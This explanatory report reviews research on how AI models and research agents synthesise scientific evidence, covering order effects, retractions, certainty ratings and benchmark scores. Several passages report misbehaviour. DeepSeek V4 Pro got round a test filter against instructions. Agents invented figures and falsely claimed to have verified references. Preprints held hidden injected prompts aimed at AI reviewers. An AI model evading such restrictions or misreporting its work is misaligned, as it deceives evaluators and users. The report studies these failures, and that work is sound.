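A synthesis should reach the same conclusion whatever order the studies are in, but its conclusion should change if half of them are replaced with studies that found the opposite. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tested both properties on film reviews and on the trials behind Cochrane reviews. It used a program called RobotReviewer to classify whether each summary of trials reported a significant effect, and compared this with the result of the actual meta-analysis.

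GPT-4, the newest model tested, did about as well as people. Its summaries matched the meta-analysis 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the reviewers' summaries, although it was slightly ahead on a measure that gives equal weight to positive and negative findings. Neither percentage is a good estimate of true accuracy because RobotReviewer makes mistakes.

Shuffling the trials changed most summarisers' conclusions for some reviews, though GPT-4 was steadier than most. Changing which trials were included caused more problems. When the researchers removed trials from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence until the meta-analysis result flipped, GPT-4's summaries agreed with the new result only 53% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised the original reviews during training, but could not confirm this.

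As a remedy, they also proposed generating several summaries, keeping one that agreed with most of the trials, and writing nothing if none did. This made the summaries more consistent with the meta-analyses by some measures. But the remedy relies on vote counting, so on Kremer's 15 trials it would have selected a summary saying that water treatment does not reduce deaths.

*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) had earlier found less sensitivity to order. Shuffling the documents significantly changed summarisers' performance on only one dataset, where the documents had originally been partly sorted by relevance. The two results are compatible because the earlier test scored the general quality of the summaries, and a summary's conclusion can be reversed while most of its wording stays the same.

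These models are now old, but order still matters for research agents because a search engine's ranking determines what they read first. A page can rank highly because it is popular or well written, neither of which makes its evidence stronger. One of the faults Yu and colleagues looked for was relying too much on sources that were prominent or that the agent had found early.

### Weak and conflicting studies

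*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models were given the same studies that the reviewers had used, so they did not have to search for evidence. For each conclusion, they had to classify the outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect as uncertain, or the data as insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed 60% of the time.

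The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain". They also did better when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions for which every study pointed to the reviewers' answer, but on only 41% of those for which none did. The models tended to accept what the trials reported. For a question in the second group, a reviewer might see that three trials all reported a benefit but call the effect uncertain because the trials were too small or too flawed to trust.

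The contrast between 92% and 41% probably exaggerates the problem, however. To decide whether a study pointed to the reviewers' answer, Polzak and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. The questions for which no study agreed are therefore those that DeepSeek V3 got wrong from every study separately, sometimes perhaps because it misread the studies. Cochrane's reviewers had also read the full papers, whereas the models had only the abstracts for 215 of the 329, and abstracts seldom contain enough detail to judge a trial's methods.

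The models still did much worse when the studies did not agree with the reviewers, even when a second prompt had them summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were based on, and usually did worse. Models that reasoned at length were not consistently better either.

More recent models have a related difficulty in deciding how much each result should change a conclusion. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, the models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that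 it was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment they had withheld from the models.

Both frontier models were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Given one of each, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. To measure how strongly the models reacted to each new result, the researchers used the weight of evidence, in units called decibans:

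weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after the result / odds before it)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, which raises a probability of 50% to 91%. The researchers then compared the size of each change with how much more often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Their summary measure, β, is 1 if the changes are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. For example, if β were 0.5, a model that moved by ten decibans should have moved by five, from 50% to 76%.

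Every model overreacted. The open model Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. A version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained on the task had a β of 0.89, and the two frontier models fell between these values. An agent that overreacts like this could change its conclusion substantially after reading one striking but weak study.

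The models also judged the relevance of results differently from experts. In the drug experiments, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. All except the specially trained models also gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome, which contain little information about any one gene. This is similar to an agent relying on a well-written overview instead of the specific trial that answers the question.

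The order in which results appeared had a modest effect. The trained model with the best overall predictions gave extra weight to early results, by about one deciban, which would raise a probability of 50% to 56%. Having a model reason before answering roughly halved an effect of that size. Combining evidence was a bigger problem for untrained Qwen3. When it was given a supporting result and an opposing one together, the change in its prediction differed from the sum of the changes each produced alone by 7.5 decibans, or a factor of nearly six in the odds. Training reduced the difference to less than one deciban.

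These were short, standardised laboratory results, and half of the hypotheses were true by design. Conflicting papers on a policy question are longer and harder to compare. But the experiment shows that models can learn to weigh evidence better, at least when researchers can train them on thousands of questions with known answers, which few policy questions have.

### Rating the risk of bias

To rate a trial's risk of bias, reviewers answer detailed questions about how researchers ran it, such as whether staff could predict which group the next participant would join. They then use the answers to rate the risk of several kinds of bias and the overall risk.

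In the early comparisons that Clark and colleagues reviewed, AI tools got between 10% and 56% of these ratings wrong, with a median of 27%. A rating counted as wrong if it differed from the human rating, but trained people often disagree with one another too, because trial reports omit details and many of the questions require judgement. If, for example, a typical reviewer matched the final agreed rating 80% of the time, an AI tool as good as that reviewer would appear to be wrong 20% of the time. The median of 27% may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, but an error rate of 56% is still poor.

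A model can also contradict itself, for example by identifying a serious flaw in a trial in its detailed answers and then rating that trial as low risk. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of consistency. A reviewer can look for such contradictions without knowing the correct rating, so the check is easy to run on every study.

Accurate ratings are useful only if they affect the conclusion. An AI-written report can include a table of study quality and still summarise all the trials as if they were equally reliable. Polzak and colleagues' results with their second prompt suggest that this is a real risk, since grading the evidence did not make the models sceptical enough of it.

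### Prior knowledge and the evidence

Models sometimes use knowledge from their training in place of the evidence in front of them. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI systems on 102 research puzzles, each of which required about 12 linked conclusions. One puzzle starts with a photograph of an iPhone and leads through its processor and titanium frame to an aircraft and then a museum. A system that mistakes the iPhone for a Samsung goes wrong from the start. The best system, GPT-5.5, got 43% of the final answers right.

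Across all the runs, the systems failed on 17,409 of 30,775 required conclusions. Another model classified these failures and attributed 34% to prior knowledge overriding the evidence, more than to any other cause. For the four dedicated deep research systems, the share was 44%. These are shares of failures, so they do not show that deep research systems override evidence more often than other systems. The category was defined as ignoring visual evidence, such as a photograph or map. Systems that work mainly from text may do this less.

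The failure rate rose along the chain of reasoning, from 49% in the first third to 55% in the middle and 69% in the last third. Guo and colleagues divided the chain by how many layers of earlier conclusions each step depended on, so the figures do not show that agents got worse the longer they worked. Later steps may fail more often because they build on earlier errors or because they are harder, and the analysis cannot separate these explanations.

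Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept false evidence. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, either from memory or with the relevant studies supplied. The models did considerably better with the studies. But when they were given factually incorrect evidence, every model tested accepted it and wrote a coherent but false conclusion.

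A good reviewer uses prior knowledge too, in proportion to how strong it is. Bayes' rule describes how:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a trial of a treatment has a Bayes factor of 20. If the treatment had a 50% chance of working before the trial, that chance rises to 95%. If the treatment contradicts well-established biology and had a one in 1,000 chance, the chance rises only to 2%. It is reasonable to doubt the result in the second case, even though the trial is just as strong.

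*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests how models handle this dilemma. In the questions and trials that Polzak and colleagues assembled, it replaces the real treatment with an invented word, a different medical treatment, something non-medical or a toxic substance. A model that follows the altered trials might endorse a poison, while one that disregards them is relying on its memory, which would be a mistake if the surprising finding were real. The best response would report what the trials found and explain why it is hard to believe.

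GiveWell did something similar when it left the Kenyan chlorine study out of its main estimate. It disclosed the decision and gave its reason, so readers who disagree can add the study back. They can't do that if an agent silently drops a study that conflicts with what it learned in training.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that they no longer consider reliable, usually because of fraud or serious error. The text often stays online and is as persuasive as before, so a reviewer or an AI system has to check whether a paper has been retracted.

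Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, the tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. The three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not complete all five correctly for any paper.

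The overviews are most relevant to evidence synthesis, because users asking about a topic may not think to ask about retractions. Microsoft Copilot included a retracted paper without a warning for two of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for eight. Asking again did not reliably help, as Consensus's answers switched between right and wrong a quarter of the time when Hammer repeated every question.

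The scoring was strict, since a tool that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. But ten of the 15 papers were the most cited retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database. General chatbots may draw on news coverage of these retractions, which could explain part of their lead over the research tools. They would probably do worse on an obscure trial that a journal had quietly withdrawn.

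Asking a model to judge a paper's quality can't replace checking whether the paper has been retracted or otherwise called into question. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, Thelwall (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The model is old and small, but newer ones face the same difficulty, because the report of a fabricated trial can describe excellent methods.

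Checking whether a paper has been retracted is comparatively easy. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* found that SciSpace, Consensus and Elicit handled retracted papers inconsistently, and recommended checking important papers in PubMed or the Retraction Watch database. A tool could do this automatically for every paper it cites. This would still miss unreliable papers that haven't been retracted yet, and reviews or web pages that relied on a paper before it was retracted.

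Unreliable trials have misled human reviewers, sometimes for years. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, published several trials of hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that hospitals gave to critically ill patients through a drip. Reviewers pooled these trials with others, and journals later retracted dozens of Boldt's papers. Excluding his trials changed the evidence that starch increased deaths from borderline to clear. The reviewers had followed accepted methods, but those methods largely assumed that the trials had taken place as described.

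### Fabricated papers and planted text

Research fraud used to take time, which limited how much of it reached the literature. Businesses known as paper mills now sell fabricated studies in bulk, and language models have made these studies cheaper to write. AI-written text also makes up an estimated 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited in answers about topics such as politics, health and the environment. Such text can be accurate, but a large supply of similar pages makes it harder to tell how many independent sources support a claim.

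Experiments on repetition and false evidence suggest why this is dangerous. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to a claim when the same text appeared twice, and those in *MedMeta* based conclusions on false evidence. Neither team tested mass-produced papers in a real literature search, so these results don't show how often such papers change an AI synthesis.

Pooling trials offers limited protection against fabricated data. If five fabricated trials each report a 40% reduction and five equally precise genuine trials show no effect, the pooled reduction is 23%. The inconsistency between the two groups should prompt a closer look, but it would be harder to notice if the fabricated trials reported a smaller benefit.

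Human reviewers can look for fabricated trials by checking whether researchers registered the trial before it began, looking for impossible numbers or copied tables, and asking for the original data. A letter like those Kremer's team sent can reveal that a trial has no data. These checks are slow, and many teams skip them. An AI agent could run the numerical checks on every paper, but most agents cannot contact the researchers or visit the trial site.

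A web page or paper can contain instructions to an AI system that a human reader would not notice. The model may follow them because it receives its instructions and its sources as one stream of text. In 2025, reporters found preprints in which authors had hidden requests for AI reviewers to praise the work. Similar hidden text could affect which studies an agent includes in a synthesis or how favourably it describes them.

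Developers can make this harder by training models to treat retrieved text only as material to analyse, and by limiting what an agent can do after reading an untrusted page. Users can restrict the search to known databases, though this would exclude some of the agency reports and local studies needed to answer questions about poorer countries. They can also require the agent to list the separate studies behind each conclusion, with a registration number and retraction status where these exist. This list makes copied claims and missing studies easier to spot, whether they result from an attack or a mistake.

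## Stating how certain the evidence is

After weighing the studies, a reviewer has to decide how much certainty to express. The same trials and calculations could lead one reviewer to write "chlorination reduces child deaths by a quarter" and another to write "chlorination may reduce child deaths by a quarter". An official might fund a national programme after reading the first sentence, but only a pilot after reading the second.

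### How reviewers rate certainty

Cochrane, the World Health Organization and many guideline panels rate the certainty of evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It has four levels, and its guidance includes suggested standard wording for each.

| Certainty | What reviewers believe about the true effect | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
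| High | It is close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so one review can have high certainty about diarrhoea and very low certainty about deaths. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, usually by one or two levels at a time, for any of five problems:

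- Risk of bias: flaws in the studies' methods may have distorted the results.
- Inconsistency: the results differ between studies for reasons that nobody can explain.
- Indirectness: the people, interventions or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the data are so sparse that the true effect could be large or negligible.
- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results are probably missing.

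They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

The evidence on child deaths from Kremer and colleagues' trials would start at high certainty. A reviewer might lower it for inconsistency, because the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a large benefit to harm. Publication bias is also a concern, since many of the research teams had no data on deaths to share or did not reply. For a question about chlorine dispensers in Malawi, the reviewer could lower the rating a further level for indirectness, because some of the trials tested filters or springs and most took place elsewhere. The reviewer might therefore write that water treatment in general "probably reduces" child deaths, but that the Malawian programme only "may reduce" them.

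A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it does not replace this rating. An AI system that copies the interval correctly but omits the rating leaves out most of what GRADE assesses.

Fleming and colleagues (2016) studied 608 Cochrane reviews and found high-certainty evidence for the first main outcome in only 13.5% of them. In more than half, the certainty was low or very low. An assistant that always wrote "reduces" would therefore usually overstate the evidence. The ratings are judgements, however, and two trained reviewers can rate the same evidence differently.

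### Three kinds of false confidence

False confidence means stating more certainty than the evidence, or the system's own accuracy, justifies. One kind is reporting an effect when the evidence is very uncertain. The cited source is real and on the right topic, so a reader can notice the error only by comparing the source's wording with the report's. Under GRADE, "reduces" indicates evidence two levels more certain than "may reduce" does, and ChatGPT-5 has tended to use the unhedged wording.

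An AI research assistant can also invent precision, such as by reporting a risk reduction of 23.4% that no source contains. The overall conclusion may be reasonable, but a reader could mistake the figure for a measured result. Readers can catch this by searching the cited source for the number.

A system can also answer a question without having the information it needs. If the answer comes from its training data, there may be no source to check, and a wrong answer looks the same as a correct one.

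### Testing conclusions against Cochrane

Jung and colleagues' test on 268 Cochrane reviews is part of a larger benchmark, SciConBench. They built it by turning the stated objectives of 9,107 reviews into questions, with the reviewers' conclusions as the answers. All 268 reviews were published after the tested models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised them.

Each system wrote one paragraph per question. Most could search Google, open web pages and search a database of papers. A filter removed Cochrane's pages and anything newer than the review in question. Any false confidence appeared even though the instructions told the systems to describe the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence and to say when it was limited, low in quality or inconsistent.

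To score the paragraphs, one set of language models split them into single facts. Another model then labelled each fact as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the review. The scores are:

factual precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

factual recall = share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions that the AI's paragraph covers

As in the tests of extraction, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

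Suppose a review of home chlorination reaches five conclusions: chlorination probably reduces diarrhoea, the evidence on deaths is very uncertain, families may use less chlorine over time, no trial measured harms, and researchers should run longer trials. An AI system's paragraph contains eight facts:

| AI system's statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Chlorination probably reduces diarrhoea | Supported |
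| Families may use less chlorine over time | Supported |
| The trials were randomised | Supported |
| Most of the trials took place in rural areas | Supported |
| Chlorination cuts child deaths by 25% | Contradicted |
| Many families dislike the taste | Unsupported |
| Chlorine costs less than a filter | Unsupported |
| Dispensers work better than bottles | Unsupported |

Precision is 4/8 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.44. Recall is 2/5 = 0.40, because only the first two statements match any of the five conclusions. The supported statements about the trials' design and location raise precision but not recall, because they appear in the review but not among its conclusions. F1 is 0.42.

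The claim about deaths is the one most likely to mislead a ministry, but the score hardly reflects this. If the review had not discussed deaths, the claim would be unsupported instead of contradicted. Precision would then rise to 0.50, but recall would not change and F1 would rise to only 0.44. Replacing the claim with "the evidence on deaths is very uncertain" would improve both precision and recall, raising F1 to 0.61.

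### What the systems got wrong

The table shows the results for the eight systems in the main test, all from 2025. The last column gives the share of paragraphs with at least one contradicted fact when the filter was on.

| System | F1, Cochrane available | F1, Cochrane blocked | Paragraphs with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 0.508 | 0.337 | 73% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 0.427 | 0.315 | 75% |
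| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 74% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 0.351 | 0.237 | 62% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.392 | 0.220 | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 | 61% |
| DR Tulu | 0.175 | 0.145 | 45% |

Searching added little once the filter was on. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without any tools, about the same as the best agent's 0.337 and higher than the 0.300 it scored with filtered search. One possible reason is that Cochrane updates its reviews, so a model may have been trained on an earlier version of the one in the test.

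Across all the set-ups, including those with Cochrane available, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the paragraphs contradicted the review at least once, although only 3.6% to 8.4% of individual facts were contradicted. Long paragraphs have more chances to include an error. GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per paragraph and DR Tulu about 16, which largely explains why GPT-5.1 had far more paragraphs with a contradiction, even though a slightly smaller share of its facts were contradicted (4.5% against 5.3%).

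Omissions were much more common than contradictions. With Cochrane blocked, the systems left out between 62% and 85% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Longer paragraphs covered more of the conclusions but also contained more unsupported claims. All the systems except DR Tulu did worse on reviews of interventions than on other kinds, and most aid and health budgets pay for interventions.

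Jung and colleagues found synthesis errors in 18 of 20 agent logs. These included overly broad conclusions and claims that a treatment works when the evidence was "insufficient" or "very uncertain". Agents sometimes made such claims after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Other logs contained exact effect sizes that appeared in none of the retrieved sources. There is no count of how many logs contained each type of error, so the share that overstated certainty is unknown.

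For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, reducing "cardiovascular risk factors and incidence". The Cochrane review rated the evidence as low to very low certainty and called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. Researchers can measure a diet's effect on risk factors such as blood pressure within weeks, but heart disease takes years to develop, so the evidence can be good for risk factors and poor for heart disease. The model described the evidence for both as high-quality.

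The systems also described moderate- or high-certainty evidence as low-certainty. This mistake can do as much harm as overconfidence if it leads a ministry to reject a programme that works. An assistant that added "more research is needed" to every finding would sound careful without helping anyone tell strong evidence from weak.

### How much the scores mean

Nobody knows how well an independent team of people would do on this test. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as if an AI system had written them, and these scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring process loses little information when the answer is right. Another expert team might still score much lower, because it might emphasise different outcomes or choose different studies, as GiveWell and Kremer's team did for water treatment.

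The labels are also uncertain. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on 69% of them. Their kappa was 0.519, which is usually considered moderate, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more often on recall (83%, with a kappa of 0.658). An automated judge then labelled the full test, and it agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

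Even a small error rate in the labels could inflate the share of paragraphs with a contradiction. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted, a paragraph of 30 facts would have a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of containing at least one false contradiction. The real rate may be lower, but these errors affect the headline range more than they affect the average scores.

Precision measures agreement with one review rather than truth, so an unsupported claim may still be true. In the chlorine example, families often do dislike the taste, whether or not the review mentions it. Between 94% and 100% of the paragraphs contained at least one unsupported fact, but this reflects how short the Cochrane texts are as much as how well the systems performed.

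Even some of the contradictions are debatable. On surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3 Deep Research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found "no statistically significant improvement" from early open surgery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues present this as a reversed effect, but both statements could be accurate because the system described one kind of surgery and the review covered a broader group of procedures. A patient could still draw the wrong conclusion from the system's statement.

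Blocking Cochrane makes the test harder than ordinary use, because a doctor's AI assistant can find the relevant Cochrane review and report its conclusion, which is often its best option. The filter also blocked any web page containing the word "Cochrane", which many other good reviews mention. This probably had a limited effect, since the filter blocked at most 7.3% of the systems' attempts to open a page. It affected Google searches far more. For most systems, it removed results from about half to four-fifths of searches.

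The filtered score is the better guide for a question that no good review has answered, because the unfiltered scores partly measure whether a system can find an existing answer. The systems looked for one despite instructions not to use Cochrane reviews. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around the filter by requesting a review's text from another database, using an identification number it had memorised. Jung and colleagues then closed this loophole.

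### Newer models and consumer tools

In results from September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411 with Cochrane blocked. Its precision was 0.440 and its recall 0.450, close to the scores in the chlorine example. The other six models had F1 scores between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the largest share of the reviewers' conclusions (0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264), which gave it an F1 of 0.312.

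These results come from a different set of 185 reviews, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress. One model, Kimi K3, scored 0.308 on 100 of the older reviews and 0.323 on the newer set. This suggests that the two sets are about equally hard and that most of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is real. But newer models may have been trained on some of the reviews, since the set goes back to July 2025.

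Princeton's public dashboard, *SciConBench*, now tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories every month. It adds newly published reviews and keeps three older models as fixed controls, so readers can tell whether higher scores come from better models or easier questions. The September results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are stronger models overall, so the scores of 2025 systems should not be assumed to apply to them.

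Jung and colleagues also tested three consumer tools on the original 268 questions, with Cochrane available. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, had an F1 of 0.522. Google AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, had 0.384, and Google AI Mode had 0.361. At least one contradicted fact appeared in 51% of OpenEvidence's paragraphs, 56% of AI Overview's and 59% of AI Mode's.

OpenEvidence did slightly better than the best agent in the main test but still missed about half of the reviewers' facts, even though the answer was freely available. The questions were also more favourable than real ones, because each specified the population and treatment and asked for a discussion of uncertainty. Someone who types "is the DASH diet good for your heart" gives the tool much less information.

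### Invented figures

SciConBench does not count invented statistics separately. A better source is the OPPO AI Agent Team's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which classified the faults in about 1,000 reports.

The team first built a test called FINDER. Seven experts rewrote 100 research tasks to specify the length, scope and format of each report, and added 419 checklist items on what the reports should contain. The team then developed DEFT, a list of 14 types of failure. They used five language models to generate categories from the agents' records, then had three experts label samples to compare the experts' judgements and refine the definitions.

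Under DEFT, 39% of the errors were in generation (writing the report), about 33% in retrieval and 28% in reasoning. The most common type was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent writes professional-looking material without support. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, this made up nearly 20% of all errors. The figure is a share of errors, so it does not mean that one report in five contained invented material. The word "strategic" suggests an intention to deceive, which classifying reports cannot establish.

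In one case, an agent stated that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although the data needed to calculate this were not public. That return would have turned $1 into about $196, a gain large enough that a reader should want to see the source, though it doesn't prove the figure false. The decimal place makes the claim more persuasive, because people seldom write "30.2%" unless they have measured something.

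AI agents seem to invent some material when a search fails. The Decoder describes agents that planned to use a database, could not get access, and filled the empty sections anyway. A human reviewer who cannot get the data can leave a gap in the table, but an agent told to produce a complete report has less reason to do so. Another agent listed 24 references and said it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research.

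The number of generation errors varied widely between systems. Over the 100 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research made 29, o3 Deep Research 71, Kimi K2 87 and WebThinker, an open-source agent, 94. These counts cover all five types of generation failure, including fabrication. They are converted from FINDER's scores, which use the formula 100 × cos(errors/100 × π/2) and make the differences hard to see. The systems ranked differently on citations, where o3 was the most accurate at 66% and Gemini reached 57%. A user who chose an agent for its citations could therefore get more errors in the writing.

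All of these systems date from 2025, and newer agents may invent less. Based on the test, it is worth telling any agent to mark missing information as missing. Users can also require a source and an exact quotation for every number, so that each takes seconds to check. The same check would expose some of the invented references that have reached published reports.

### Answering without knowing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its test asks factual questions in fields such as health, law, business and software, and lets models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

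wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out the questions that a model gets right. It shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. Late 2026 results differ enormously between models:

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
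| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The two OpenAI figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and apply to the models' maximum effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in that overall index, so a strong model can still guess a lot. The rates can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59% may not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more, because the firm removed easy questions from the test in October.

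A model could achieve a low guessing rate by refusing to answer anything difficult, so a low rate does not by itself make a model more useful. The firm's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, helps show the trade-off. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right, and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. That implies a guessing rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

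Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 would thus give about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 24% of Fable 5.1's were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. Someone who will check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1 because it finds more right ones, but someone who will copy the answers into a briefing should prefer Carbon. However, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that Google had at first released both Carbon and Argon only to selected users.

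These rates are for short factual questions, and an agent that can look up the answer should need to guess less often. Evidence synthesis also requires a model to recognise when nobody knows the answer because the evidence is very uncertain. More searching might turn up a trial result that the model lacks, but an agent can conclude that the evidence is very uncertain only after finding and judging the studies. A model could be good at indicating when it lacks a result and still report weak trials as if they had settled the question.

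### Spin in human writing

People also overstate evidence. One form of this, which researchers call spin, is wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data justify. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They found spin in 18% of the titles, 58% of the abstracts' conclusions and 50% of the full papers' conclusions. A common method was to emphasise a secondary outcome or a subgroup with a better result.

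Reviews have the same problem. Nascimento and colleagues (2020) found spin in the abstracts of about eight in ten of 66 systematic reviews of treatments for low back pain. The rate may be lower in other fields. Neither figure is directly comparable with SciConBench's. Boutron's team chose trials whose authors had a disappointing result to explain, and both teams looked for particular kinds of favourable wording rather than any contradiction. Both figures still show that confident wording in a published abstract is weak evidence that the result is certain.

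Spin also influences experts. In a randomised trial by Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), 300 clinicians read cancer abstracts either with spin or rewritten to remove it. Both versions contained the same data, but clinicians who read the ones with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial, by a modest 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

AI systems are exposed to spin because they often read only abstracts, where spin is more common than in the full text. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models abstracts from the same experiment. Spin affected the models' ratings more than it had affected the clinicians', and the models repeated it in plain-language summaries. But they could generally recognise spin when asked to look for it, and suitable instructions reduced its effect. A user can therefore ask an agent to state each trial's main planned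 outcome and its result before reading the authors' conclusion, which makes a favourable secondary finding harder to mistake for the main one.

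## Complete reviews by AI and by people compared

Error rates for single steps do not show how good a finished review will be, because some errors leave the conclusion unchanged, while several minor ones can add up to a wrong conclusion. Some researchers have therefore compared AI with people on whole reviews, or on most of the steps in one. The results most favourable to AI come from teams that tested their own systems.

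### Redoing Cochrane's reviews

The strongest evidence for AI so far comes from otto-SR, a system that screens papers, extracts their results and rates their risk of bias. According to the developers' web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers into text, GPT-4.1 screens them and o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models date from around the beginning of 2025. The workflow starts with records the user uploads, so its results provide little evidence about searching, the step where AI tools have done worst.

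Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on screening and extraction.

| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping eligible studies | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Rejecting ineligible studies | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

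They then ran otto-SR on all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database, a total of 146,276 records. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. With the new data, two effects became statistically significant and one ceased to be significant. An official relying on the original reviews might therefore have drawn a different conclusion in up to three of the 12 cases, although an effect can cross the threshold of significance without changing much in size.

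Some of the 50 extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, because the team updated the reviews as well as reproducing them. The extra studies were probably also concentrated in a few reviews. An earlier version of the paper gave a median of two per review, but the mean for 50 studies across 12 reviews is about four.

The human researchers in this test did badly by the standards of other studies. They missed 18% of the eligible studies, compared with 13% for single reviewers and 3% for pairs in the randomised trial of abstract screening by Gartlehner and colleagues. otto-SR missed 3.3%, about the same share as the pairs. The comparison is loose, since otto-SR's test also included screening full papers, but it suggests that the system may match two careful reviewers but not far outperform them.

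The developers have also softened their claims. In the first version of the abstract, they said that language models could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", and that otto-SR had done 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. The current version omits all three claims and adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the screening and extraction before the meta-analyses. The updated Cochrane results are therefore evidence about an AI-assisted review, and nobody knows what the conclusions would have been without those two people's checks.

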